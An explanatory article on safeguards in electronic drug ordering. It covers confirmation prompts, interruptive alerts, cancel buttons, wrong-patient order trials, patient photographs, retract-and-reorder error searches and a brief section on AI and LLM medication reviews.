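# Confirmation steps, cancel functions and alert fatigue in AI-assisted prescribing

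## How a drug order is entered, checked and cancelled

An order entry system is software that clinicians use to enter, sign, change and cancel orders for drugs and tests. Most such systems include clinical decision support, which gives clinicians patient-specific warnings or advice while they work. Computer entry has eliminated illegible prescriptions but made other errors easier, such as clicking the wrong row in a list.

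*Global burden of preventable medication-related harm in health care* (Panagioti, Hodkinson and colleagues, 2024) pooled 100 studies of 487,162 patients for the World Health Organization. It found preventable harm from medicines in 5% of patients overall and 4% in high-income countries. About a quarter of that harm was severe or life-threatening. Of all the preventable harm, 53% arose when a clinician ordered or prescribed the drug, and 36% arose during later monitoring and reporting, which safeguards on the ordering screen cannot fully cover. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals.

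### From the doctor's screen to the bedside

In an invented but ordinary example, a man with rheumatoid arthritis is in hospital, and his doctor wants to continue his methotrexate, 15 mg by mouth once a week. Methotrexate is also a cancer drug, and some cancer patients take it daily. An arthritis patient who takes his weekly dose every day can die of it.

The doctor opens the patient's record. In some hospitals, a confirmation prompt then appears, which the doctor must answer before the order can proceed. It typically shows the patient's name, age and bed number above a button that reads "Yes, this is my patient". The doctor clicks the button, picks methotrexate from a list and moves on to the dose and frequency. The frequency may already be set to "weekly", because the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) recommends that default for oral methotrexate in its 2024–2025 best practices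 for hospitals.

If the doctor changes the field to "daily", ISMP wants the software to respond with a hard stop, an alert that the user cannot pass without changing the order or obtaining outside approval. In this case, someone must verify a cancer diagnosis that justifies daily doses before the order can proceed, so the alert blocks a doctor who selected "daily" by accident for a patient without such a diagnosis.

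Most warnings are less restrictive than that. An interruptive alert stops work until the user responds, but the user may respond by continuing with the order, which is called an override. *Applying human factors principles to alert design increases efficiency* (Russ, Zillich and colleagues, 2014) describes how this works in the system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). As soon as a prescriber has filled in an order for ibuprofen, a box opens that lists the patient's allergies to it and its interactions with the patient's other drugs. Any alert the prescriber overrides there appears again in another box at signing. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that most of the alerts studied are interruptive, and that the alerts mainly concern laboratory results, dose ranges, and conflicts between a drug and another drug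 or a medical condition.

A non-interruptive alert appears on the screen, but the user can ignore it. For the methotrexate order, it could be a line of amber text under the dose field that reads "Last kidney test: 4 months ago". Russ and colleagues cite a simulation in which both kinds of alert reduced prescribing errors compared with no alert, but the error rate with non-interruptive alerts was 3.6 times as high as with interruptive ones. This supports using interruptive alerts, though not for every warning. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* (Marcilly, Ammenwerth and colleagues, 2018) condenses nine published sets of design advice into 60 principles. One of them is to reserve interruptive alerts for severe dangers and show the rest as messages that need no action.

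Before signing, the doctor may see a preview of what the order will produce. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert for high blood pressure in kidney disease that put accepted orders into a shopping cart, where the user could "pend", "sign" or "cancel" them. Such a cart is a natural place for a preview. For a 15 mg dose of methotrexate, a useful preview would show the total over the next four weeks, which is 60 mg if the order is weekly and 420 mg if it is daily.

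The signed order then goes to a pharmacist, who checks it against the patient's record and either approves it or calls the doctor. Marcilly and colleagues recommend showing the pharmacist why the doctor overrode a warning, which helps with this check. One of the design flaws they collected came from a system that showed clinicians' reasons to nobody.

Next, someone takes the drug from the shelf. *Preventing dispensing errors by alerting for drug confusions* describes a pop-up for this stage: "Caution for drug name confusion: DexamethaSONe or dexamphetAMINe?" One click removes it. Of the pharmacists and technicians who had noticed the pop-up, about three-quarters said they checked the drug when they saw it. Only 8.8% said it had prevented a mix-up in their pharmacy, while 76% said they had the right drug anyway. These figures come from people's recollections in a survey, so at best they give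 a rough idea of how many errors the pop-up caught.

The nurse is the last to handle the order. The nurse scans the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the packet, and the software compares both with the order. If the packet holds the wrong drug or the wristband belongs to another patient, the software shows a mismatch warning before the patient takes the drug. ISMP (2026) includes better use of scanning in its current list of best practices for hospitals.

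### What "Cancel" cancels

A doctor who reconsiders an order will look for a "Cancel" button. In most software, that button closes a box without changing anything. In a drug warning, it may cancel either the warning, so that the order stands, or the order itself. Marcilly and colleagues use the word both ways in their list of principles. One principle has the software cancel an alert once the clinician has corrected the problem, and another calls for a tool inside the alert that cancels the order.

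Russ and colleagues gave 20 VA prescribers fictitious patients and a copy of the VA's alerts. The prescribers had used the VA system for an average of seven and a half years. The box that appears at signing has a "Cancel" checkbox beside each order. To drop a drug, the prescriber must tick the checkbox and then press a button labelled "Cancel Checked Order(s)". Twelve of the 20 said aloud that they meant to cancel or discontinue a drug but never pressed the button, and the order went through. The live system would have shown an error message at that point, which the copy could not do, so the figure overstates the danger on a real ward. Two prescribers thought the checkbox was for marking the drugs they wanted.

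The researchers also tested a redesigned alert, without the checkbox and with the buttons "Accept order" and "Cancel order" further apart. Two prescribers said they were going ahead with an order but pressed "Cancel order", even though the label named what the button would cancel. Russ and colleagues suspect that the button's position at the lower right misled them, since many programs put "Next" there.

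"Accept" is also ambiguous. In *Utilizing a user-centered approach to develop and assess pharmacogenomic clinical decision support*, three testers could not tell whether the button approved the software's recommendation or their own original order. The alert also had no "Cancel" button for leaving the warning without further action until the designers added one partway through the tests.

Once an order is signed, cancelling it requires a new instruction, which has to reach whoever is about to dispense or give the drug. For outpatients, this should go to the pharmacy as a separate electronic message called CancelRx. *Analysis of medication therapy discontinuation orders in new electronic prescriptions* found 9,735 new prescriptions in a single week, 0.7% of the total, in which the prescriber had instead typed an instruction to stop or change a drug into a free-text field. A busy pharmacy can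 easily overlook such a note and keep supplying the old drug.

### Slips, lapses and planning errors

Which safeguard helps depends on what caused the error. The usual way to classify errors comes from the psychologist James Reason, and *What do family physicians consider an error?* explains his terms. A slip is a failure of attention in which a visible action goes wrong, as when a doctor means "weekly" but clicks "daily". A lapse is a failure of memory, as when she forgets to restart a patient's methotrexate after an operation. In a planning error, which Reason called a mistake, the action goes as intended but the plan is wrong, because the person lacks the necessary knowledge or applies a rule that does not fit the case.

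Nurses make the same kinds of error. In *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?*, an experienced nurse described giving co-codamol, which combines codeine with paracetamol, to a man whose prescription had just changed to plain codeine. This was a slip, as she had seen the word "codeine" but was busy and went by what he had always taken. A newly qualified nurse's error came from misunderstanding how many "when required" doses a patient could have in a day. A barcode scan would have caught the co-codamol because the packet did not match the order, but it can miss a misunderstanding about the daily limit because the patient, packet and order may all match.

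Slips seem to be the most common of the three. In *Prescribing errors in a Brazilian teaching hospital*, 34 junior doctors reported 105 prescribing errors, and slips were the leading cause, ahead of deliberate rule-breaking, gaps in knowledge, lapses and misapplied rules. The mental health nurses described 16 slips and lapses and five planning errors. Both counts rely on what clinicians recalled, though, and people notice a wrong click more easily than a gap in their own knowledge.

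A prompt or preview lets users check whether their action matches their intention. This works for slips, where the action differs from what the user intended, but not for planning errors, where the intention itself is wrong. A doctor who believes that arthritis patients take methotrexate daily will see nothing wrong with "420 mg". Catching that error requires a person or system with knowledge the doctor lacks.

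| Safeguard | Slip | Lapse | Planning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation prompt | Yes, if the user reads it | No | No, the user confirms a sincere belief |
| Preview | Yes, if the result looks odd | Only if the gap is visible | Rarely |
| Interruptive or non-interruptive alert | If a rule covers the case | If a rule looks for the missing item | Yes, if the rule is right and the user takes the advice |
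| Hard stop | Yes, for the few orders it covers | If it demands the missing entry | Yes, for the few orders it covers |
| Cancel function | Yes, once someone notices | No, there is no order to cancel | Only after someone learns better |
| Pharmacist's review | Often | Sometimes | Yes, if the record shows the problem |
| Barcode scan | Wrong patient or wrong packet | No | No, the packet matches the wrong order |

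An alert can fail to prevent an error even when the prescriber reads it. Russ and colleagues saw no prescriber click past an alert box without examining it, yet the median prescriber made four errors out of a possible 11 with the original alerts and two with the redesigned ones. Six prescribers using the original design missed a total of 19 alerts because the text ran below the visible part of the box. Showing an alert again at signing helped little, as four prescribers changed to the correct action and three changed to a wrong one. The redesign altered many features at once, so the study doesn't show which changes reduced the errors.

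### How researchers measure the safeguards

Sensitivity is the share of real errors that a check flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged orders that are real errors. Suppose 10,000 orders contain 100 errors, and a check flags 80 of those errors along with 5% of the 9,900 sound orders, or 495 false alarms. Its sensitivity is 80%, but its positive predictive value is 80 out of 575, or about 14%, so roughly six of every seven alerts are false. Most of the trouble with alerts arises because errors are rare compared with sound orders.

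The override rate is the share of alerts that users pass without changing the order. It is a crude measure of how often users disregard alerts, because a doctor can override an alert without ignoring it. In the kidney disease alert, for example, doctors could select "will order different dose" as a reason for overriding. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from receiving many alerts, especially irrelevant or repeated ones. A clinician quoted in *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* described the experience: "The more that you see it the more you think maybe that it's OK".

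An adverse drug event is harm to a patient caused by a drug or by an error in its use. It can be an unforeseeable allergic reaction or an overdose. A near miss is an error that someone caught before it reached the patient. Some authors use the term more loosely. *Medication error in anaesthesia and critical care* applies it to any error that did no harm, which would include a wrong tablet that the patient took without ill effect. In *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) use the narrower sense and look for near misses among orders that a clinician cancels and quickly re-enters with one element changed.

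Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, without checking enough oneself. The absence of a warning is harder to guard against. Marcilly and colleagues found reports of systems that gave users no way to know which interactions the software checked, or whether it checked free-text orders at all. A doctor who types a free-text order into such a system and sees no warning cannot tell whether the order is safe or was never checked.

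### Three roles for AI

An AI prediction model can flag prescriptions by scoring each one for its likelihood of error. The clinician still sees an ordinary alert or a list of orders to review. The hope is that these flags will have a higher positive predictive value than those from fixed rules, and so cause less alert fatigue.

AI can also give written warnings. A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, can read a patient's record and describe what is wrong and what to do about it. It therefore has to identify the right problems and remedies as well as flag the right patients. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) ran an LLM on the records of 277 patients in England. It flagged every patient in whom the reviewing clinician found a problem, a sensitivity of 100%, and wrongly flagged about 17%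 of the others. But it identified all the problems and proposed the right remedy in only 46.9% of patients. The clinician could see the model's answers while grading them, which may have biased the grades in its favour, and the researchers set out to measure this risk.

Finally, AI can draft a prescription or issue one itself. A clinician checks and signs a draft, but that check is reliable only if the clinician resists automation bias. If the AI issues the prescription, no human prescriber reads a preview or answers a prompt, and the pharmacist may be the first person to see the order.

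## Asking prescribers to confirm the patient

A confirmation prompt guards against ordering a drug in the wrong patient's record. Adelman (2023) describes one such error in *One Catastrophic Error Led to a Career Preventing Wrong Patient Ordering Errors*. A junior doctor meant to order methadone, a strong opioid, for a 35-year-old man, but clicked on the record of an elderly woman who was in hospital with bronchitis and an irregular heartbeat. A pharmacist approved the order and a trainee nurse gave her the drug. Several hours later, staff found her unresponsive, put in a breathing tube and moved her to intensive care.

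Scanning her wristband would not have helped, because the order was in her own record. The only remaining clue was that methadone is an unusual drug for bronchitis. Adelman later tested two prompts meant to stop such orders at the ordering screen.

### A click, a typed check or nothing

Clinicians seldom report wrong-patient orders, so Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, first needed a way to count them. They searched for retract-and-reorder events, which they defined as orders that a clinician placed for one patient, cancelled within ten minutes and re-entered for another patient within the next ten. Of the 223 events they checked, 170 were wrong-patient orders, a positive predictive value of 76.2%.

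The search found 5,246 such orders in four hospitals in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a page from Adelman's research centre, gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders. One in six clinicians had placed an order for the wrong patient that year, and one in 37 inpatients had an order in their record meant for someone else.

The trial ran from December 2010 to June 2011 and randomly assigned clinicians to three groups. In the first group, opening the order screen brought up the patient's name, sex and age, and the clinician clicked once to confirm them. In the second, the order screen stayed blocked until the clinician typed the patient's initials, sex and age. The third group saw no prompt. Adelman and his colleagues compared the groups over 901,776 ordering sessions by 4,028 clinicians. A session is a series of orders that one clinician places for one patient.

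The single click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and typing the details reduced them by about 40% (29% to 50%). Because these errors are so rare, a reduction in the odds is practically the same as a reduction in the number of errors. Both prompts worked, but the click may have had very little effect, while the effect of typing is useful even at the low end of its range.

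Typing also took longer. Lombardi, Gaston-Kim and colleagues (2016) built a similar prompt for a hospital in the Bronx and reported in *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* that typing added 6.6 seconds to each session. A single click presumably takes much less time.

### A prompt with a forced delay

The trial lasted about six months, which may be too short to show whether clinicians start answering a prompt out of habit. In *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (2015), Green, Hripcsak and colleagues studied a prompt in five emergency departments for two years. The prompt appeared at the start of each ordering session and asked only for confirmation, but clinicians had to wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm.

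Wrong-patient orders fell by 30% immediately. A summary in NEJM Journal Watch reported a drop from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders. After two years, the rate was still 24.8% below its starting point.

This evidence is weaker than Adelman's because Green and his colleagues compared periods before and after the change without randomising anyone. They checked the first result against inpatients at the same hospitals and the reduction remained, so a general improvement across the hospitals is unlikely to explain the initial drop. But many other things can change in an emergency department over two years, which makes the 24.8% reduction less certain than the initial 30%.

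At least some clinicians evidently read the prompt. They looked at it for an average of 4.2 seconds, well beyond the forced wait. The average was 4.9 seconds when they then reported having the wrong patient and 4.1 seconds when they did not.

### Why typing might work better than clicking

Typing might help more because of how these errors arise. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, reviewed 15 studies of wrong-patient orders. They cite Adelman's 2013 study, in which interruptions accounted for more than 80% of the errors. Only about 10% came from clicking on a neighbouring name in a list.

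In a typical interruption, a doctor might have Mr Shah's record open when a nurse asks for a painkiller for Mrs Cole. The doctor might agree, turn back to the screen and order the painkiller for Mr Shah instead. In one of the studies that Garrod and colleagues reviewed, a clinician said that nurses and other doctors take the opportunity to ask questions when they see a colleague sitting at a computer.

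The 80% figure comes from a count of errors alone, so it can't show how much an interruption raises the risk. Interruptions are so common in hospitals that many correct orders must follow them too. Garrod and colleagues found evidence that errors are also more likely when two patients have similar surnames or ages, or lie in nearby beds. Krummrey, Sauter and Hautz (2024), in *Risk factors for wrong-patient medication orders in the emergency department*, found the same for patients of the same sex. Doctors also blamed lack of sleep, but the one study that compared errors with correct orders found no sign that fatigue contributed.

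If interruptions are the main cause, the doctor usually knows whom the order is for but hasn't noticed whose record is open. The one-click prompt shows the name "Mr Shah", and the doctor has to read it to catch the error. But "yes" is the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, so it is easy to click without reading. With the typed prompt, a doctor who is thinking of Mrs Cole types her initials, sex and age. These don't match the open record, so the order screen stays shut even if the doctor doesn't suspect a mistake.

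Typing in the patient's details doesn't catch a wrong-patient order if the doctor copies them from the screen instead of recalling them. The Bronx prompt asked for the patient's initials and year of birth, and near-miss wrong-patient orders in the emergency department fell by 35% over eight weeks. Lombardi and colleagues noticed that the box covered only about three-quarters of the screen and left the patient's details visible behind it. A doctor who copied Mr Shah's details from there would pass the check and still order for the wrong man. Hiding those details while the box is open would improve the check.

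Some of the prompt's benefit may come before it appears. Garrod and colleagues mention that clinicians in the Bronx said it made them notice a wrong patient beforehand, perhaps because they knew they would soon have to enter the details.

The extra time could also explain the result. A prescriber who has to stop for 6.6 seconds has more chance to notice the name on the screen, whether or not they type anything. Green's prompt required only a confirmation after a wait, and its 30% reduction lies between Adelman's two results. This is consistent with a pause helping, but the studies differed in hospital, year and design. A fair test would compare typing with a click that takes equally long, but Adelman's trial had no such group.

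Even a perfect check at the start of a session would miss some later errors. If the nurse asks about Mrs Cole after the doctor has confirmed Mr Shah, the doctor may order for the wrong patient without seeing another prompt. Columbia University reports that US federal safety guidance, citing the 2013 trial, recommends that clinicians enter the patient's initials before signing an order. A prompt just before signing could catch these later mix-ups, although the trial tested prompts only when the order screen opened. Adelman adds that after the guidance came out, Epic, one of the largest US makers of patient record software, built a verification alert into its system.

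### Photographs and distinctive names

Displaying a photograph of the patient at the top of the record adds no step for the doctor. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, studied 2,558,746 orders in a Boston emergency department that had begun a campaign to photograph patients at registration. The rate of wrong-patient orders was 186 per 100,000 without a photograph and 133 with one. After adjustment for differences between the two groups, the odds of a wrong-patient order were 43% lower with a photograph.

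*Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found a similar result at three children's hospitals in the south-eastern United States. Of 3,414,770 ordering sessions, 944 contained a wrong-patient order that the clinician had quickly moved to another child. The adjusted odds of such an order were 40% lower when the child's photograph was on file.

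A photograph of the patient appears to prevent errors as well as typing the patient's details does, without taking any of the doctor's time. But the photographs were not randomly assigned, so patients who had one may have differed from those who did not in ways that also affect errors.

It is somewhat reassuring that the two studies reached similar estimates after adjustment, because known differences between patients with and without photographs had skewed their results in opposite directions. In Boston, the sickest patients were less likely to have a photograph but also had fewer wrong-patient orders, which made the benefit look smaller. Adjustment raised the estimated reduction from 28% to 43%. At the children's hospitals, patients in intensive care and heart units were less likely to have a photograph and had more errors, which made the benefit look larger. Adjustment lowered the estimated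 reduction from 48% to 40%.

Neither analysis adjusted for how crowded the department was. When it is crowded, staff probably skip more photographs and doctors probably make more errors, so crowding alone could make photographs appear to prevent errors.

The overall trend at the children's hospitals also suggests that something besides photographs contributed to the fall in errors. The error rate fell from 31.9 per 100,000 sessions before the programme to 24.3 after its full launch, a drop of 24%. Only 16.7% of the sessions in the whole study had a photograph on file. The period after the launch made up about half the study, so even if all of those sessions came after it, only about a third of the later sessions had a photograph. Preventing 40% of the errors in a third of sessions would lower the overall rate by about 13%, so chance or some other change must account for the rest of the drop.

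Montefiore Einstein, a medical centre in New York, has registered a multi-hospital randomised trial that should be able to settle the question. In one part, clinicians see verification alerts either with or without the patient's photograph. Another part includes a group with no photograph.

Photographing patients is cheap. The Boston department spent less than $1,600 on six handheld devices and accessories, and Salmasian and colleagues expected upkeep to cost about $1,000 a year. These figures exclude the time staff spent on training and taking the pictures. Coverage was harder to achieve, as only 46% of orders had a photograph by the last four months of the study. Rzewnicki and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic children were less likely to have one, though they could not tell why. A programme like this can therefore protect some patients less than others.

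The children's hospitals did not photograph babies under six months, who look alike and often have no first name in the record yet. Distinctive names may help prevent mix-ups among these babies. Many hospitals used to enter newborns as "Babygirl Jackson" or "Babygirl Jones". When one 50-bed neonatal intensive care unit began including the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson", the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%, according to Columbia University. This was a before-and-after comparison at one hospital, but the change takes no extra time for the doctor. Since 2019 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has required distinct names for newborns.

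### Limiting doctors to one open record

US recommendations have suggested letting doctors open only one record at a time, which seems a sensible way to keep them from typing orders into the wrong one. In *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019), Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues tested this with 3,356 clinicians at a large health system in New York, randomly limiting half to one open record and allowing the others up to four.

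Over 12.1 million orders, the limit made no visible difference to wrong-patient orders, which occurred in 90.7 of every 100,000 sessions with the limit and 88.0 without it. The confidence interval runs from 10% lower odds with the limit to 20% higher, so a large benefit is unlikely.

The trial provides less evidence about the danger of having several records open while ordering, because clinicians who were allowed to open four had only one open in 66.2% of their sessions. The two groups therefore worked the same way most of the time. The emergency department results are more informative, since clinicians there had several records open in about two-thirds of sessions when the software allowed it. The odds of error there were the same in both groups, but the confidence interval runs from 17% lower to 20% higher.

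The result makes sense if interruptions cause most of the errors. A doctor with only Mr Shah's record open can still be interrupted by a conversation about Mrs Cole and then order her painkiller for him. Limiting the number of open records doesn't help the doctor notice whose record is open, but a photograph or a typed check might.

The randomised trial found no benefit from restricting the number of windows doctors could have open, even though wrong-patient orders in Boston were slightly more common when more windows were open. This is a reason for caution about the photograph studies as well.

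### The time it takes to prevent one error

A few seconds per session sounds trivial, but nearly all of those seconds go to sessions in which the doctor already has the right patient. The clinician time spent for each error prevented is:

time per error prevented = seconds added per session ÷ (share of sessions with an error × share of errors prevented)

The typed check in the 2013 trial took 6.6 seconds per ordering session, or about 183 hours over 100,000 sessions. If 58 of those sessions would otherwise have contained an error, an assumption based on the 2009 rate of 58 per 100,000 orders, the check would prevent 40% of the errors, or about 23. Clinicians would then spend about 7.9 hours on the check for each error prevented.

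That is probably too high, because a session often contains several orders and so has more chances for error than a single order. In the Boston department, the rate without photographs was 186 per 100,000 orders but 474 per 100,000 sessions. The 2019 trial counted errors by session, so its rates suit the calculation better. The table uses the rates from clinicians who could open up to four records and adds the Boston department, on the assumption that typing takes 6.6 seconds and prevents 40% of errors in every setting.

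| Setting | Sessions with a wrong-patient order, per 100,000 | Errors prevented, per 100,000 sessions | Clinician time per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient clinics, 2019 trial | 8.2 | 3.3 | 56 hours |
| All settings, 2019 trial | 88.0 | 35 | 5.2 hours |
| Emergency departments, 2019 trial | 161.3 | 65 | 2.8 hours |
| Inpatient wards, 2019 trial | 185.1 | 74 | 2.5 hours |
| Boston emergency department, no photograph | 474 | 190 | 1 hour |

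When errors are half as common, it takes twice as many prompts to prevent one. Errors are so much rarer in outpatient clinics that preventing one there takes more than 20 times as many prompts as on a ward. Hospitals have a good case for typed checks on wards and in emergency departments, but a poor one in clinics, unless the orders there are especially dangerous.

Green and colleagues reported that their delayed prompt took 1.5 hours of doctors' time for each event it prevented, which is in line with these figures. NEJM Journal Watch puts the time at 2.1 minutes per shift, or about 30 prompts at 4.2 seconds each. On those numbers, a doctor would work about 43 shifts for each event prevented. Typing the patient's details 30 times would take 3.3 minutes per shift, using Adelman's figure of 6.6 seconds each time. Practice may shorten that, since the Bronx check added 6.2 seconds at first but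 only 4.0 for clinicians who knew it better.

The one-click prompt may take less time than the typed check for each error it prevents. The two would be equal if each click took 2.6 seconds, and most people can click a button faster than that. But the click stops only 16% of errors, compared with 40% for typing. I would treat the click as the weaker option on a busy ward, where errors are frequent enough to justify the extra seconds of typing.

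These figures don't measure the time spent per patient saved from harm. The trials counted orders that the clinician cancelled within minutes, so most of the errors counted would have done no damage even without a prompt. In the *Measure Worksheet*, which records how the National Quality Forum, a US standards body, assessed this way of counting, one reviewer called the link to poor outcomes unclear for that reason. About a quarter of the counted orders were not wrong-patient orders. If the prompts reduced these and the real errors in the same proportion, the time per real error prevented is roughly a third higher than the figures above.

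But a prompt can also stop errors that nobody would have noticed in time, and the trials didn't count those. Nobody cancelled the methadone order, for example, so a search for cancelled orders would have missed it.

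## Cancelling an order after signing

Spector and colleagues cite estimates that near misses happen up to 100 times as often as errors that reach a patient, like the methadone order. In many near misses, the prescriber cancels the order and the software records the cancellation.

In 2008 Ross Koppel and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested whether quickly cancelled drug orders can reveal errors. Over 24 days at an urban hospital, they studied 114 orders that doctors had stopped within two hours. They interviewed the doctors soon after each cancellation, and a pharmacist or physician reviewed every order separately, according to *Identifying drug orders stopped within 45 minutes of prescribing*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

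Of the 53 orders that doctors stopped within 45 minutes, the researchers judged 35 inappropriate (66%, 95% confidence interval 53% to 77%), for example because the dose or drug was wrong. Of the 61 orders stopped later, they judged 28 inappropriate (46%). The samples are small, but a quick cancellation seems to be a better sign of error than a slow one.

A cancelled order suggests a mistake but doesn't prove one. Some doctors told Koppel's team that they had stopped a drug because the patient preferred something else. Doctors also didn't always catch the problem themselves, and a nurse, a pharmacist or another doctor often prompted the cancellation.

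### Finding errors in the order log

The retract-and-reorder method, which supplied the error counts in the wrong-patient trials, adds a second clue, namely what the clinician ordered next. If she cancels an order and quickly replaces it, the difference between the two orders suggests what was wrong with the original. Spector and colleagues distinguish three types:

- **Wrong patient:** the clinician re-enters the order for someone else.
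- **Wrong order:** she orders something different of the same kind for the same patient, such as another drug or another blood test.
- **Wrong parameter:** she re-enters the same order for the same patient with one detail changed, such as the dose, the frequency or the route by which the patient takes the drug.

Suppose a doctor orders 30 units of insulin at 9:00 for a patient who needs 3. She cancels the order at 9:06 and enters 3 units at 9:07. Every half hour, a program copies new orders and cancellations from the hospital's records and searches them for this sequence. It checks that the same clinician placed, cancelled and replaced the order, and that the patient and drug stayed the same. The cancellation must come within 30 minutes of the order, and the replacement within 10 minutes of the cancellation. The insulin order meets these conditions and only the dose changed, so the program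 flags a possible wrong-dose error and emails the research team.

A researcher then phones the doctor within six hours and asks what happened, using open questions that don't presume a mistake. Two clinicians read her answers and independently decide whether the order was an error, and a third settles any disagreement. An extra zero typed by accident counts as an error, while a dose lowered because a new blood sugar result had arrived counts as a false alarm. Reviewers who can't tell must record a false alarm, which keeps them from overstating the method's accuracy.

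The size of the change matters too. A switch from 29 units to 30 may only reflect how the pharmacy supplies the drug, while a tenfold change probably indicates a mistake. The wrong-dose search also excludes cases where a clinician replaces a 40 mg order with two 20 mg orders, because the total dose is the same.

In *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures to Capture Violations*, Adelman (2022) reported how often interviews at a group of New York hospitals confirmed an error. For doses, he counted only changes of at least 10%.

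| What changed | Minutes allowed to cancel / reorder | Events checked | Real errors | Positive predictive value (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 30 / 10 | 118 | 103 | 87.3% (79.9–92.7) |
| Route | 30 / 10 | 108 | 92 | 85.2% (77.1–91.3) |
| Regular or "as needed" | 30 / 10 | 51 | 40 | 78.4% (64.7–88.7) |
| Dose | 30 / 10 | 279 | 214 | 76.7% (71.3–81.5) |
| Patient | 10 / 10 | 245 | 188 | 76.7% (70.9–81.9) |
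| Patient | 30 / 10 | 329 | 212 | 64.4% (59.0–69.6) |

The last two rows show why the wrong-patient search stops at ten minutes. Extending it to 30 minutes adds 84 events, of which only 24 (29%) were wrong-patient orders. Some false alarms can arise by coincidence, such as when a doctor cancels a duplicate order for one patient and then orders the same drug for another.

Searches within a single patient's record are less likely to pick up coincidental matches. When Spector and colleagues lengthened the cancellation window for wrong-frequency orders from five minutes to 30, the predictive value fell only from 88% to 86%, while the number of events found in a year of orders rose from 6,184 to 13,186. The longer window roughly halves the number of orders a trial would need to test a safeguard against this error.

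The results held up fairly well when the hospitals moved to different software. Preliminary predictive values for dose, frequency and route in the new system were between 75% and 81%. But researchers interviewed whichever clinicians they could reach on weekdays during office hours, and tired doctors working alone at night may cancel orders for different reasons.

The causes of error identified in the interviews also differ from those in clinicians' recollections. Slips or lapses accounted for 97% of wrong-patient orders. But 62% to 69% of the wrong-dose, wrong-frequency and wrong-route orders were planning errors, mostly because the doctor had not adjusted the order for the patient's weight, age, test results or other illnesses. Clinicians caught 93% of the wrong-patient orders themselves, while pharmacists and other colleagues caught a large share of the errors in dose, frequency and route.

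Doctors rarely spot their own planning errors, so a retract-and-reorder event does not prove that the doctor noticed the error unaided, even when she cancelled the order herself. A cancel function depends on the people who check the order as well as on the doctor who placed it.

### A year of cancelled orders

Spector and colleagues counted every order that clinicians placed in a large health system in 2018. The table shows how many orders the clinicians retracted within 30 minutes and what they did next.

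| | Drug orders | Other orders | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placed | 5,462,029 | 15,939,957 | 21,401,986 |
| Retracted within 30 minutes | 259,171 | 126,794 | 385,965 |
| Share retracted | 4.7% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Re-entered with a parameter changed | 81,506 | 26,577 | 112,114 |
| Re-entered for another patient | 5,764 | 5,773 | 11,537 |
| All other retractions | 171,901 | 94,444 | 262,314 |

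The drug and non-drug counts for changed parameters add up to 108,083, about 4,000 short of the stated total. Adelman's earlier report on the same data lists 85,567 drug orders with changed parameters, so the missing orders are probably drug orders. The paper's text also gives wrong-patient orders as 3.6% of retractions, but the counts work out to 3.0%.

Clinicians retracted drug orders about six times as often as other orders. A drug order has more details to get wrong than a request for a blood test, and pharmacists question it. There are also more harmless reasons to change a drug order, such as a tablet strength that the pharmacy doesn't stock, so the sixfold gap doesn't mean that errors were six times as common in drug orders.

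Among the drug orders with a changed parameter, clinicians changed the dose in 20,153, the frequency in 12,353 and the route in 5,556. In about half, the change was something else or unknown.

The "other retractions" include orders that clinicians replaced with a different drug, errors they cancelled without replacing, and cancellations unrelated to any error. To see how many were errors, Adelman's team asked clinicians about a sample of all orders retracted within 30 minutes, whether or not a new order followed. Of the 214 drug orders in the sample, 156 (73%) were errors.

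If the same share held for the whole year, clinicians would have cancelled about 189,000 erroneous drug orders, roughly 520 a day and 3.5% of all drug orders placed. This estimate is rough because of how the team chose its sample, but it suggests that searches for a changed patient or parameter miss more than half of the cancelled errors. Those two patterns cover 87,270 drug orders, which is less than half of the estimate even if every one was a real error.

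Many of the rest are probably duplicates. A doctor who orders the same drug twice only has to cancel one order, without placing a new one. Devin, Cullinan and colleagues (2022) adapted the method for an Irish maternity hospital, where it flagged 84 events in 27,407 drug orders. According to their abstract, reproduced in IVTeam's *Prescribing errors in electronic health records*, 71 of these were confirmed errors, including 54 duplicates. The prescribers had reported none of the 71.

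### Errors that leave no cancellation

Staff reports miss far more wrong-patient orders than the log does. In *Automated Retract-and-Reorder Measures to Improve Medication Safety*, Adelman told AHRQ that his hospitals used to receive about six reports of these errors a year, whereas the automated search found 10,000. Some of those will be false alarms, but even a third of them would be thousands of unreported errors.

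The search misses errors that people notice late, as well as those that nobody notices. Some ordering software lets clinicians mark a cancelled order as "void", meaning that someone entered it by mistake. In one study that Garrod and colleagues reviewed, the median time from ordering to voiding was 0.38 hours (about 23 minutes). A ten-minute window would have missed more than half of those cancellations.

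The search also misses errors that someone else corrects, because it requires the same clinician to place and cancel the order. If a junior doctor orders the wrong dose and her supervisor replaces it, the error isn't counted. In another of the studies that Garrod and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists voided nearly half of the erroneous drug orders. Spector and colleagues suggest extending the method to orders that a second clinician corrects and to replacements with more than one change.

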